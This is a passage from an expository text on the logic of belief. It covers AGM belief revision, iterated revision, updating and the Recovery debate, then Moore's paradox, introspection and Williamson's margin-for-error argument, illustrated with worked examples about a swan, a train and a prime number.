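| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K + p ⊆ K * p | If the new information does not contradict her old beliefs, she keeps them all. |
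| Consistency | K * p is consistent if p is | She ends up with contradictory beliefs only if the new information contradicts itself. |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K * p = K * q | The wording of the information makes no difference. |
| Superexpansion | K * (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K * p) + q | Learning p and q together gives her nothing beyond what she would get by revising by p and then adding q. |
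| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K * p, then (K * p) + q ⊆ K * (p ∧ q) | If q is compatible with her beliefs after she learns p, learning both together gives her everything she would get that way. |

Gärdenfors explains that the motive is informational economy. Acquiring information takes effort, so an agent should not discard it needlessly. The postulates enforce this strictly when the evidence is consistent with the agent's beliefs, since Inclusion and Vacuity then make revision the same as expansion. They are much weaker when the evidence contradicts her beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they then allow her to forget everything except the new information and its consequences. Ingrid could see the black swan, forget where she lives, and still satisfy all eight postulates. Some logicians have therefore proposed further postulates that protect beliefs unrelated to the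 evidence.

Two equations connect contraction with revision. The Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, breaks revision into two steps:

**K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p**

To accept that the bird is black, Ingrid first gives up her belief that it is not black, and then adds the belief that it is. Giving up a belief, called contraction, makes her less certain, so it adds worlds to her belief worlds. Here it adds the most plausible world where the bird is black, so her belief worlds become s1 and s3. She now has no view on the bird's colour, but she still believes that it comes from Sweden. Adding "The bird is black" then removes s1 and leaves s3.

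The Harper identity, named after William Harper, runs the other way:

**K ÷ p = K ∩ (K * ¬p)**

To stop believing p, an agent keeps only the beliefs she has now and would still have if she learned that p was false. When Ingrid stops believing "The bird is not black", she keeps the sentences true in both s1 and s3, which gives the same intermediate state.

A theorist can take either operation as basic and use one of the equations to define the other operation. Caie holds that even someone who rejects both definitions should accept the equations as norms. On this view, an agent whose policies for giving up and replacing beliefs violate the equations has made a mistake, even if each policy satisfies its own postulates.

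### Nested spheres

In 1988 Adam Grove proved that ranking the worlds and obeying the AGM postulates come to the same thing. He pictured the ranking as a system of nested spheres, which are simply sets of worlds. The innermost sphere contains the agent's belief worlds, each larger sphere adds less plausible ones, and the outermost contains every world. Ingrid's spheres are {s1}, {s1, s2}, {s1, s2, s3} and {s1, s2, s3, s4}. To revise by p, she finds the smallest sphere that contains a world where p is true, and adopts all the p-worlds in it. (Grove assumes that there is always a smallest one, which could fail only if there were infinitely many spheres.)

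Grove's theorem states that a method of revision satisfies all eight postulates if and only if some assignment of spheres to belief sets produces it. Spheres satisfy Inclusion and Vacuity because when p is true in one of the agent's belief worlds, the smallest sphere with a p-world is the innermost one, so she only discards the belief worlds where p is false. For the last two postulates, suppose that q is true in some of the most plausible p-worlds. The worlds among them where q is true are then the most plausible worlds where both p and q are true, so learning both together has the same result as learning p and then adding q.

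The other direction is more surprising, since the postulates never mention plausibility. In a small model, we can recover the ranking by asking what the agent would believe if she learned only that the actual world was either w or v. If she would believe it was w, then w is more plausible to her, and if she would remain undecided, the two are tied. Much of the theory depends on comparisons of this kind. The logician Hans Rott showed that, given the first six postulates, the last two hold exactly when revising by "p or q" always gives the outcome of revising by p, the outcome of revising by q, or what those two outcomes have in common.

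### Same beliefs, same evidence, different conclusions

Ingrid's colleague Otto also starts with s1 as his only belief world, so the two agree on every question the model can express. But he ranks s4 above s3. When they see the black bird, Ingrid adopts s3 and Otto adopts s4:

| | Are all European swans white? | Is the bird from Sweden? | Is the bird black? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ingrid | no | yes | yes |
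| Otto | yes | no | yes |

They now disagree about everything except the colour of the bird, although they started with the same beliefs and both satisfied all the AGM postulates. Camargo (2026), in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision*, attributes such differences to how firmly each person holds each belief. Ingrid trusts her record of where the bird came from, while Otto trusts the generalisation about swans.

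Gärdenfors and Makinson called this firmness epistemic entrenchment and developed a theory of it. The theory ranks sentences instead of worlds, and an agent who has to give up a belief starts with the least entrenched. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, laws of nature should generally be more entrenched than single facts because they explain more. That favours Otto, though "All European swans are white" is a weak example of a law. Entrenchment and spheres permit exactly the same methods of revision, so choosing between them doesn't settle who is right about the swan.

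Two agents with the same beliefs can also revise them differently because they hold them for different reasons. In an example from the encyclopedia, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, while Bob infers the second from the first and from his belief that Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects Ms Smith to vote for it, but Bob expects her not to.

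Abe and Bob have the same logically closed belief set, because their beliefs have the same consequences, so AGM has to represent the difference between them by giving them different rankings. An alternative is to represent each man by a belief base, a list of basic beliefs that is not logically closed. Unlike a ranking, the list shows why the two men differ.

### Beliefs held conditionally

Ingrid and Otto differ before either of them sees the bird, and a logic of belief can express the difference with a second operator. B(q | p) means that the agent believes q conditional on p, and is true when q holds in all the most plausible p-worlds. At the start, Ingrid believes that the bird is from Sweden conditional on its being black, and Otto believes, on the same condition, that it is not. Ordinary belief is the special case where p is a trivial truth.

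A conditional belief differs from a belief in the "if... then" sentence of elementary logic, which is true whenever its first part is false. At the start, Ingrid is certain that the bird is white so, with "if... then" understood this way, she believes both "If the bird is black, it is from Sweden" and "If the bird is black, it is not from Sweden". She holds only the first as a conditional belief.

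AGM belief sets cannot include conditional beliefs as ordinary sentences without creating a conflict. The philosopher Frank Ramsey suggested a test for such beliefs, by which someone believes "If p, then q" when she would believe q after revising her beliefs by p. In 1986 Gärdenfors proved that if the belief set contains every conditional that passes this test, no method of revision can satisfy a plausible set of postulates, except in trivial cases. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem. You believe that the man in the next hotel room is completely deaf, and then you stop believing it. You now have reason to accept that if you practise the trumpet at midnight, you will keep him awake. You have gained a belief by giving one up, but in AGM, contraction can never add a belief.

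One response, from Levi, is to keep the test but leave conditionals out of the belief set. In the plausibility models that Caie describes, conditionals are sentences of the language with their own operator, and the AGM postulates apply only to ordinary factual sentences. Each world in these models can have its own plausibility order, so an agent can have beliefs about her conditional beliefs. If all her belief worlds have the same order as the actual world, she also has positive and negative introspection about those conditional beliefs.

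### A second piece of evidence

Ingrid now believes that the bird is a black swan from Sweden. She then checks its old ring and learns that it does not come from Sweden. What should she believe now?

The AGM postulates barely constrain this, because they allow her to replace her whole ranking when her belief set changes. An example from Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl, which Caie repeats, shows how bad the result can be. You believe that a distant animal is not a bird and cannot fly, but also that if it were a bird, it could fly. Then you learn that it can fly, and AGM permits you to come to believe, for no further reason, that if it is a bird, it cannot fly.

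To handle repeated revision, a theory needs a rule for turning the old ranking into a new one. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, a survey of the field, describe three:

- **Conservative revision** (also called natural revision) moves the most plausible p-worlds to the top and leaves the rest of the order alone. Craig Boutilier proposed it in the 1990s.
- **Moderate revision** (usually called lexicographic revision) moves every p-world above every world where p is false, and keeps the old order within each group.
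- **Radical revision** deletes the worlds where p is false and keeps the old order among the others.

Here is what the first two rules do to Ingrid's ranking, which runs from most to least plausible:

| | Conservative | Lexicographic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | s1, s2, s3, s4 | s1, s2, s3, s4 |
| After "The bird is black" | s3, s1, s2, s4 | s3, s4, s1, s2 |
| After "It is not from Sweden" | s2, s3, s1, s4 | s4, s2, s3, s1 |

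The rules agree after the first piece of evidence. After the second, conservative revision puts s2 first, so Ingrid believes that the bird is white, even though she has learned nothing new about its colour and the ring gave her no reason to doubt what she saw. Lexicographic revision puts s4 first, so she still believes that the bird is black, concludes that it came from somewhere else, and goes back to believing that European swans are white. She would have reached the same conclusions if she had learned both facts at once.

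Conservative revision fails here because it changed the ranking as little as possible, promoting only s3. The other world with a black bird, s4, stayed at the bottom, below two worlds with a white one. When the ring ruled out s3, the most plausible remaining world had a white bird. She therefore went back to believing that the bird was white, as she had before she opened the trap, although the ring gave her no reason to change her mind about its colour.

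Radical revision also ends with s4, since it deletes s1 and s2 when she sees the black bird. However, it makes what she has learned permanent. Suppose she rubs the feathers and finds that the black was soot and the bird is white. She has deleted every world with a white bird, so she is left with no belief worlds, as she was when there was no ranking. With lexicographic revision she would fall back on s2 and believe that the bird is a white swan from outside Sweden.

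### The Darwiche-Pearl postulates and their limits

In 1997 Darwiche and Pearl proposed general conditions on repeated revision. They first changed what the postulates apply to. In AGM, the belief set alone determines how an agent will revise, so whenever she returns to the same beliefs she must also return to the same conditional beliefs. That seems too strict, because she may have learned something along the way. Under conservative revision, for instance, if Ingrid sees a black bird and then discovers the soot, her only belief world is s1 again, but s3 has moved ahead of s2. Darwiche and Pearl therefore treat revision as a change from one ranking to another, and add four postulates:

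1. If q implies p, then learning p and then q has the same result as learning only q.
2. If q contradicts p, then learning p and then q also has the same result as learning only q.
3. If learning q alone would make the agent believe p, then she still believes p after learning p and then q.
4. If learning q alone would not make her believe that p is false, then learning p and then q does not make her believe it either.

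Each postulate corresponds to a condition on the ranking. When the agent learns p, the first preserves the order among the p-worlds, and the second preserves the order among the worlds where p is false. The other two compare a p-world with a world where p is false. Under the third, a p-world that was more plausible stays more plausible, which rules out the case of the flying animal. Under the fourth, a p-world that was at least as plausible stays at least as plausible.

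None of Darwiche and Pearl's four postulates prevents Ingrid from forgetting the swan's colour. The first two do not apply because "It is not from Sweden" neither implies nor contradicts "It is black". The third does not apply because, at the start, learning that the bird was not from Sweden would not have made her believe that it was black. The fourth does not apply because, after learning this, she would still have believed that it was not black. Conservative and lexicographic revision both satisfy all four, so meeting the postulates does not guarantee that a rule handles this case well.

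The second postulate also seems too strong. In an example that Caie takes from Robert Stalnaker, you have no idea what an animal is or what colour it is, and you think the two are unrelated. Someone tells you that it is a red bird. An expert then tells you that it is not a bird. It seems reasonable to go on believing that it is red, but the postulate rules this out. Because "It is not a bird" contradicts "It is a red bird", you must believe what you would have believed if you had heard only the expert, who said nothing about colour.

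Lexicographic revision has the same defect, since it satisfies the postulate. If you hear "It is a bird" and "It is red" as separate reports, you can give up the first and keep the second, but if you hear them as one sentence, you lose both. Whether you still believe it is red should not depend on whether the information came in one sentence or two. A better rule would need information about which parts of a message are independent of one another, and a ranking of worlds with a single sentence as input doesn't include that.

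### Putting revision into the language

So far, we have revised the agent's model from outside. But an agent can also have beliefs about how she would revise, and AGM's language cannot express them. Krister Segerberg complained that AGM "is not really logic; it is a theory about theories". In the 1990s he began to develop dynamic doxastic logic, which adds revision to the language itself. The formula [\*p]q means that q is true after the agent revises by p. For example, B[\*black]B(from Sweden) means that Ingrid believes that if she learned that the bird was black, she would believe that it was from Sweden.

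To evaluate [\*p]q at a world, we reorder the worlds according to the chosen revision rule, then check whether q is true at the same world in the new model. An ordinary belief operator instead takes us to other worlds in the same model. In the version that Caie presents, we revise the ordering at every world, so an agent who learns a fact also believes that she believes it.

Johan van Benthem showed in 2007 that the new operator adds convenience but no expressive power. Every formula that contains it is equivalent to a longer one without it. For factual sentences, the simplest case is

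**[\*p]Bq ↔ B(q | p)**

In words, the agent will believe q after learning p exactly when she already believes q conditional on p. (The restriction to facts is necessary because some sentences about one's own beliefs, such as "It is raining and I do not believe it", become false when one learns them.)

The equivalences for conditional beliefs after revision show exactly where conservative revision goes wrong. Suppose the agent learns p, and we want to know whether she will then believe r conditional on q:

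- If q is true in at least one of the most plausible p-worlds, she will believe r conditional on q if and only if she now believes r conditional on p and q together.
- If q is false in all of them, she will believe r conditional on q if and only if she already does.

In the second case p disappears from the condition, so the evidence has no effect on what she will believe if she later learns q. This happened to Ingrid because the most plausible world with a black bird was s3, where the bird is from Sweden. Lexicographic revision is more lenient because it keeps p in the condition if p and q are both true in some world, however implausible, and both are true in s4.

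### When the world changes

Ingrid learned about a bird whose colour had been the same all along. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon argued in the early 1990s that learning of a change in the world calls for a different operation, which they called updating.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the difference with a table that has either a book or a magazine on it, but not both. If you learn that there is a book on the table, you should conclude that there is no magazine. But if you learn that somebody has just put a book there, you should not conclude this, because the magazine may have been there already.

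You start with two belief worlds, one with only a book and one with only a magazine. Revision selects from the set as a whole, so it keeps the first world and discards the second. Updating changes each world separately, so the first world stays as it is and the second becomes a world with both. After updating, you are certain about the book and undecided about the magazine.

Moving Sally's marble was an update in this sense because it changed the facts at a world. When Sally looks in the basket, she revises her beliefs, because the marble was already in the box.

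Katsuno and Mendelzon also showed how to represent the difference between revision and updating by attaching times to sentences. The original belief is that either a book or a magazine, but not both, was on the table at time 1. Revision adds that a book was there at time 1, and updating adds that a book is there at time 2. Only the revision, combined with the original belief, implies that there was no magazine at time 1. With times attached, much of the apparent difference between the two operations is a difference in what the agent has learned.

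### Giving up a belief and getting it back

Logicians have argued more about Recovery than about any other AGM postulate. It requires that if an agent gives up a belief (contraction) and later adds it again, she regains every other belief she lost with it. This is plausible in simple cases. If you stop believing that you have a dollar in your pocket and then find it, you seem to have the same beliefs as before.

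The standard counterexample to Recovery is about Cleopatra. You have read in a book that she had a son and a daughter. A friend tells you that the book was a novel, so you give up the belief that she had a child, and with it the beliefs about the son and the daughter. Then a reliable source tells you that she did have a child. Recovery requires you to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although your only source for that was the novel.

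This result is unavoidable in the sphere model. To give up p, you keep your old belief worlds, where p is always true, and add the most plausible worlds where it is false. Adding p again removes exactly the worlds you added, which leaves your old belief worlds. Between these two steps, you have no view on whether Cleopatra had children, but you still believe that if she had any, she had a son and a daughter. Nobody who had just found out that the book was fiction would keep that belief.

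Almeida and Casals report numerous counterexamples to Recovery, and say that no weaker replacement has gained wide acceptance. One candidate, Core-retainment, allows a belief to be dropped only if it contributed in some way to the one being removed. For logically closed belief sets this postulate implies Recovery, although it looks weaker. Rott and Maurice Pagnucco's "severe withdrawal" avoids Recovery but ties unrelated beliefs together. Of any two beliefs that are not logical truths, there is at least one that the agent cannot give up without also giving up the other. A scholar who believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* should be able to give up either belief and keep the other.

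A better reply is to use belief bases. If your basic beliefs are "Cleopatra had a son" and "Cleopatra had a daughter", you have to delete both to stop believing that she had a child. When you later add "Cleopatra had a child", nothing brings the other two back. Bases also suit computers, because a closed belief set is infinite and programs that revise stored information, including the AI memory systems in a later section, need a finite list. However, the result depends on how the list is written, as it did for Abe and Bob.

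Another reply is that the example is not a pure contraction, because you stopped believing that Cleopatra had a child when you learned that the book was a novel. If we model this as revision by that fact, the most plausible worlds where the book is a novel may well include some where she had only a son. You then need not return to believing that she had both children. This defends Recovery by narrowing the cases it covers, since people seldom give up a belief without learning something.

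The dispute over Recovery makes no difference to revision. Caie notes that revision defined by the Levi identity satisfies all eight revision postulates even when the contraction in its first step violates Recovery.

### Evidence that deserves no belief

The Success postulate requires the agent to accept whatever she is told. If a passer-by tells Ingrid that the swan in her trap is made of glass, she must believe it and rearrange her other beliefs to fit. Almeida and Casals add that AGM treats new information inconsistently, since it overrides even the most entrenched beliefs when it arrives but loses its special status as soon as it is in the belief set. Ingrid's observation of the swan, for example, overturned a belief about every swan in Europe, but she lost it after receiving a note about where one swan came from.

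Several theories allow an agent to reject information. In screened revision, which Makinson proposed in 1997, she has a set of core beliefs and ignores anything that contradicts them. In credibility-limited revision, she revises as usual if the information belongs to a set of credible sentences, and otherwise changes nothing. In selective revision, she can accept part of a message. If she hears that a black swan attacked a child in the park, she might believe that there was a swan and wait for confirmation of the rest.

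A defender of AGM can reply that these theories leave its postulates intact for information the agent has decided to accept. On this view, AGM was only ever about the second step, revising beliefs to include that information, and Success applies only once that step begins. The reply is fair, but it moves much of the difficulty to the first step, deciding what to accept. That decision depends on which beliefs are core and which sentences are credible, and the formal theories mostly take this as given.

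A ranking with numbers can combine the two steps. Camargo assigns each world a degree of implausibility, with 0 for the belief worlds, and compares several ways to change the numbers. One of them adds 1 to every world where the new information is false, and then subtracts the same amount from every world so that the lowest number is 0 again. If s1 to s4 start at 0, 1, 2 and 3, then repeated reports that the bird is black have this effect:

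| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | What Ingrid believes about the bird |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | It is white. |
| First report | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | It is white. |
| Second report | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | She has no view. |
| Third report | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | It is black. |

This rule violates Success, and Camargo prefers a numerical version of lexicographic revision for formalising the ideas behind AGM. But this rule describes reasonably well how someone might respond to a series of doubtful witnesses. It describes Ingrid at the open trap poorly, because she should not need to look three times. A modeller could fit her case by making a clear observation add more than a rumour, but would then have to decide how much more.

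## “It is raining and I do not believe it”: what believers can believe about themselves

In the 1940s the philosopher G.E. Moore drew attention to sentences like "I went to the pictures last Tuesday, but I don't believe that I did". Such a sentence could be true, since people forget seeing films, but nobody could sensibly assert it. Páez lists small changes that remove the oddity in *Moore's Paradox and the Logic of Belief*. "It is raining but he does not believe it", "It was raining but I did not believe it" and "Suppose that it is raining but I do not believe it" are all fine. An ordinary contradiction, such as "It is raining and it is not raining", is still absurd in the past tense or after "suppose".

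“It is raining and I do not believe it” is as strange to think as it is to say. One explanation is that someone who asserts that it is raining presents herself as believing it, and the second half of the sentence denies that she does. This is right, but it only explains why the sentence is strange to say. Hintikka's explanation, from his 1962 book, covers both cases.

### Hintikka's derivation

In symbols, Moore's sentence is p ∧ ¬Bp. Hintikka asked what happens when the agent believes it:

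1. Suppose that B(p ∧ ¬Bp).
2. Then Bp, because p follows from what she believes. (Closure)
3. Also B¬Bp, for the same reason. (Closure)
4. From line 2, BBp. (Positive introspection)
5. By lines 3 and 4, she believes both that she believes p and that she does not. (This contradicts consistency.)

So an agent with these three properties can never believe the sentence, although it may be true of her. Hintikka called it "necessarily unbelievable by the speaker". It sounds absurd aloud because we presume that people can believe what they say. The problem does not depend on the word "I". Mira cannot believe "The train is late and Mira does not believe it", but her colleague can, because the sentence is about Mira's beliefs and not his.

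The same assumptions rule out the variant "It is raining and I believe that it is not". If Mira believed this, she would believe that it is raining, and so believe that she believes it. She would also believe that she believes it is not raining. But a KD45 agent believes that her own beliefs are consistent, so Mira cannot believe both of these things about herself.

The argument needs all three assumptions. Without closure, an agent could believe the whole sentence but neither half. Without consistency, she could have no belief worlds and so believe everything. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (Yamada 2026) gives a two-world model in which positive introspection fails. It is raining in one world and dry in the other, and each world has a single arrow, which leads to the other. In the dry world, the agent's only belief world is the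 rainy one, where she believes that it is dry. So in the dry world she believes "It is raining and I do not believe it", and her beliefs are consistent.

### Learning a Moore sentence

Mira's colleague phones and says, truthfully, "Your train is late and you don't believe it." As before, the actual world is w3, where it is dry and the train is late, and her belief worlds are w1 and w2. His sentence is true at w1 and w3, where the train is late and she has no view on it. It is false at w2 and w4, where the train is on time. Deleting those two leaves w1 as her only belief world, so she now believes that the train is late, and the sentence has become false. Holliday and Icard (2010), in *Moorean Phenomena in Epistemic Logic*, quote Hintikka's remark that saying such a thing to someone "has the effect of making what is being said false".

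This is a problem for AGM, the theory of belief revision from the previous section. Its Success postulate requires an agent to believe whatever she learns. Its Consistency postulate requires her new beliefs to be consistent if what she learns is consistent, and Moore's sentence is. Hintikka's derivation shows that an agent with closure and positive introspection cannot satisfy both postulates when she learns Moore's sentence. Caie describes two replies.

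One is to restrict Success to sentences without belief operators. This still covers every sentence that AGM's founders considered, because their languages had no such operators. Sentences about the weather or the trains stay true when somebody announces them, because the announcement changes only what people believe. The restriction could also be looser. Holliday and Icard point out that a true sentence stays true after every truthful announcement if it is built from basic facts and their negations with only "and", "or" and "believes", as in "The train is late and Mira believes that it is raining". Only sentences that deny a belief can become false when truthfully announced, and not all of them do.

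The other reply takes the objects of belief to be propositions about a fixed time, instead of sentences whose truth can change. On this view, Mira learns that at 5:00 the train was late and she did not believe it. At 5:01 she can believe this without conflict, just as anyone can say "It was raining but I did not believe it". Caie concludes that anyone who wants to keep Success as a basic principle should formulate AGM in terms of such propositions.

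Adding times deals with the phone call but not with every Moorean proposition. Suppose that the colleague says at 5:00, "Your train is late, and at 5:01 you will not believe that it is." The times are fixed, and the prediction may be true. Yet at 5:01 Mira cannot believe it, for the reason Hintikka gave. Success therefore still needs an exception for information about what the agent will believe once she has finished revising. (A later section deals with sentences that are about their own believability.)

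### Moore sentences in disguise

Holliday and Icard call a sentence self-refuting if it is false after every truthful announcement of it. For belief, they exclude announcements that would leave the agent with no belief worlds. They prove that, for a single introspective agent, every self-refuting sentence is a Moore sentence, though it may not look like one.

The proof relies on introspection to flatten nested beliefs, so that "She believes that she believes p" reduces to "She believes p". We can therefore rewrite any sentence about one agent's beliefs as a list of alternatives, joined by "or", that mention only plain facts, what the agent believes, and what she leaves open. An alternative is a Moore conjunction if its plain facts and the agent's stated beliefs together rule out something it describes her as leaving open. An example is "The train is late, she thinks the board may say 'on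 time', and she believes that the board is right." This implies, without stating it, that she doesn't believe the train is late. Once she learns that it is late, she can no longer leave open that the board says "on time".

Some sentences become false when truthfully announced in some situations but not in others. For an introspective agent, these too have a Moorean source, but without introspection there are other sources. Suppose Mira doesn't know whether her train is late and, lacking negative introspection, doesn't know that she doesn't know. The train is on time, but she considers it possible that it is late and that she knows this. Her colleague says, "You don't know whether your train is late." This rules out the world where it is late, so she now knows that it is on time, and what he said is no longer true. If Mira were introspective, she would have learned nothing from his statement.

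The theorem doesn't hold in reverse, because a disjunction of Moore conjunctions can remain true after it is announced. In an example adapted from Holliday and Icard, Mira knows only that it is raining, her train is late, or both. Her colleague says, "Your train is late and you don't know it, or your train is late and it is raining and you don't know that it is raining." In fact the train is late and it is raining.

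| | Worlds she leaves open | Is the sentence true? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before he speaks | late and raining; late and dry; on time and raining | yes |
| After he says it once | late and raining; late and dry | yes |
| After he repeats it | late and raining | no |

The first announcement rules out the world where the train is on time. She then knows that the train is late, but not that it is raining, so the second half of the sentence is still true. When he repeats the sentence, he rules out the dry world. Holliday and Icard prove that in S5, the standard logic of knowledge, the sentences that always become false after enough repetitions are exactly the ones that nobody can know, and also exactly the ones that always give the hearer new information.

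Yamada, whose paper appeared in September 2026, asks how being unknowable relates to being unbelievable. A sentence is unbelievable in a logic if no agent in any model of it believes the sentence, and unknowable if no agent ever believes it while it is true. (Treating knowledge as true belief is crude, but it is harmless here. If a sentence can't even be a true belief, it can't be knowledge on a stricter definition.)

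| Logic | Can an agent believe p ∧ ¬Bp? | Can she know it? | Are the unbelievable sentences the same as the unknowable ones? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K (closure only) | yes | no | no |
| KD (adds consistency) | yes | no | no |
| KD5 (adds negative introspection to KD) | yes | no | no |
| KD4 (adds positive introspection to KD) | no | no | yes |
| KD45 and S5 | no | no | yes |

The two notions coincide whenever the agent's beliefs satisfy consistency and positive introspection. Suppose such an agent believes a sentence. By consistency, she has at least one belief world. The sentence is true there, and by positive introspection she also believes it there. So if she can believe a sentence, she can believe it truly.

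Yamada also shows that a sentence q is unknowable exactly when it is equivalent to q ∧ ¬Bq. This follows almost directly from the definition, since "nobody can truly believe q" means that whenever q is true, the agent does not believe it. Holliday and Icard's theorem is more informative, because it identifies what the sentence must contain.

### What an ideal believer can admit

Mira cannot believe of any particular claim that it is true and she doesn't believe it, but she can believe that at least one of two claims is a truth she doesn't believe. Suppose she leaves open exactly two possibilities: either the train is late and the shop is open, or the train is on time and the shop is shut. Then she believes "Either the train is late and I don't believe it, or the shop is shut and I don't believe it", because the first half is true in one of her belief worlds and the second half is true in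 the other. Yamada uses a sentence of this form to show that two Moore sentences joined by "or" can be believable even in KD45.

A KD45 agent can believe that she has missed some truths, but under the usual semantics she cannot believe that some of her beliefs are false, because she believes that whatever she believes is true. Steinsvold (2020), in *Some Formal Semantics for Epistemic Modesty*, notes that it seems rational to believe that some of one's own rational beliefs are false, given how often people are wrong, and offers two alternative semantics under which KD45 allows this. Ordinary people don't seem to find it harder to admit that they have made mistakes than to admit that they have missed things, so the difference between the two in KD45 counts against it as a description. Whether it also counts against KD45 as a norm depends on whether a rational person may knowingly hold beliefs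 that cannot all be true, a question the preface paradox will raise again.

### How much introspection the paradox supports

It is tempting to argue from Moore's paradox to positive introspection, since Hintikka used one to explain the other. But Páez shows that a weaker axiom is enough:

**Bp → ¬B¬Bp**

Under the weaker axiom, if she believes p, she does not believe that she doesn't believe it. This directly contradicts lines 2 and 3 of the derivation, and it allows her to believe p without having any view about whether she does. Páez argues that such a state is possible, since the description "Mary believes that it is raining but she does not believe that she believes it" is not absurd. It becomes absurd only when Mary says it about herself. The weaker axiom explains that too, because her sentence is another Moore sentence, with "I believe that it is raining" in place of "It is raining".

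Páez also reports that Rieger (2015), in *Moore's Paradox, Introspection and Doxastic Logic*, showed how to block the paradox in KD by adding as an axiom the negation of a sentence that states it. Páez considers this ad hoc. But if the added axiom is that nobody believes p ∧ ¬Bp, closure makes it equivalent to Páez's own axiom. In that case, his axiom only restates that the sentence is unbelievable, without explaining why. Positive introspection would explain why, but only if we have an independent reason to accept that principle.

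Shoemaker (2010), in *Moore's paradox and self-knowledge*, an essay that first appeared in 1995, discusses Max Black's example "Oysters are edible, but I don't believe that they are". Shoemaker's reason for accepting a form of positive introspection, which he developed in several essays of that period, starts from an imaginary person who is "self-blind". She is rational and intelligent, and she understands what belief is, but she can learn about her own beliefs only as other people do, by watching what she says and does. The argument runs roughly as follows:

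1. She is as intelligent as we are, so she can see that it would be absurd to assert a Moore sentence, and she avoids doing so.
2. If someone asks whether she believes that oysters are edible, she can see that she should say "yes" whenever she would say "yes" to "Are oysters edible?"
3. She also sees when it is useful to tell people what she believes, for instance when they need to predict what she will do.
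4. So she talks and acts exactly as someone who knows her own beliefs would.
5. There is then no good reason to deny that she knows them, so she was not self-blind after all.

Shoemaker concludes that for a rational person who has the concept of belief, believing that she believes something adds little or nothing to believing it. The argument is weakest at its last step, because a critic can say that she has only learned a rule for answering questions. But if she accepts the answers she gets from the rule, and reasons and acts on them, it is hard to say what more she would need to have a belief about her beliefs.

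This is a claim about what belief is in rational people, so it bears on the descriptive reading of the model. It also gives some support to the normative reading, because it implies that anyone who has the concept but lacks this self-knowledge is not fully rational. *Belief and Self‐Knowledge* (2016) is more directly normative and argues that believing a Moore sentence always involves some degree of irrationality. Suppose a woman says lifts are safe but always takes the stairs, and her therapist convinces her that she doesn't believe they are safe. She may then think, "Lifts are safe, but I don't believe that they are." If she believes this, Hintikka's derivation describes her wrongly, but it can still identify what is wrong with her state of mind.

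Even if we accept Shoemaker's argument, it falls well short of establishing axiom 4. It covers only people who have the concept of belief, and it is most convincing when they are considering the question. Axiom 4 applies to every belief, including those it generates, so an agent who believes something must also believe that they believe it, believe that they believe that, and so on without end. The argument offers no obvious support for negative introspection.

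### Williamson's margin for error

Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that hardly any of our mental states are transparent to us. His main example is someone who feels cold at dawn and warms up very slowly until noon. The same argument applies to Mira's belief about the rain:

1. At 5:00 the drumming is loud, and Mira believes that it is raining. By 6:00 it has faded to silence, and she no longer believes it. The change is so gradual that she can't detect any difference from one second to the next.
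2. Suppose that her mind is transparent, so that whenever she believes that it is raining, she knows that she believes it.
3. Knowledge requires a margin for error. If she knows at one second that she believes it, then she still believes it a second later. Otherwise she would be almost as confident a second later, on almost the same basis, and be wrong, so her judgement would be too unreliable to count as knowledge.
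4. By 2 and 3, if she believes it at one second, she believes it at the next.
5. Applying this 3,600 times, she still believes at 6:00 that it is raining, which contradicts 1.

Williamson keeps the margin for error and gives up transparency. He holds that Mira sometimes believes that it is raining without being in a position to know that she believes it. The argument resembles the puzzle about removing grains from a heap, but Williamson denies that it exploits the vagueness of "believes". He says that step 3 depends on what knowledge requires and would still hold if we gave "believes" an exact boundary.

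Someone who agrees with Shoemaker will reject step 3. If believing that she believes it is part of believing it, the two states end at the same moment, and she is never wrong. Williamson can answer that her confidence that she believes it would still fade gradually, so just after the boundary she would be nearly as confident as before, and mistaken to that extent. The two sides disagree about whether a belief and the belief that one has it are a single state, or two states, one of which tracks the other imperfectly.

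Step 2 is about knowledge, whereas axiom 4 only requires Mira to believe that she believes. To apply the argument to axiom 4, we must also assume that her opinions about her own mind are no more precise than her ability to tell its states apart. Suppose that her confidence that it is raining has five levels, from 0 to 4, and that she believes it is raining when her confidence is at level 2 or above. At each level, she also leaves open that her confidence is one level higher or lower. At level 2, for example, it is raining in all her belief worlds, but her confidence level is 1 in some of those worlds, 2 in others and 3 in the rest.

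| Level of confidence | Does she believe that it is raining? | Does she believe that she believes it? | Does she believe that she does not believe it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | no | no |
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 0 | no | no | yes |

Positive introspection fails at level 2 and negative introspection at level 1. At level 3 she believes that she believes it, but she doesn't believe that she believes that she believes it. But she never believes "It is raining and I do not believe it", because no row has "yes" in both the second column and the last. She obeys Páez's weaker axiom at every level. People whose introspection fails in this way would find Moore's sentence just as absurd, so its absurdity is no evidence against Williamson.

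Williamson's argument counts against introspection as a description of any creature with limited powers of discrimination, which includes every human. It doesn't affect the idealised reading, since a modeller can stipulate that the agent detects every change in her own mind. At level 2, Mira has weighed the noise properly and drawn the right conclusions, and her only shortcoming is that she cannot measure her own confidence more finely. A defender of the normative reading of positive introspection has to call that a failure of rationality, which is harder to accept than the claim that she should not contradict herself.

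## An unnoticed factorisation: believers who miss the consequences of their beliefs

A friend asks Ruth whether 2021 is prime. She can multiply and divide, and she knows that a prime has no divisors except 1 and itself. She finds that 2, 3, 5 and 7 do not divide it, gets bored, and says it is probably prime, although it equals 43 × 47.

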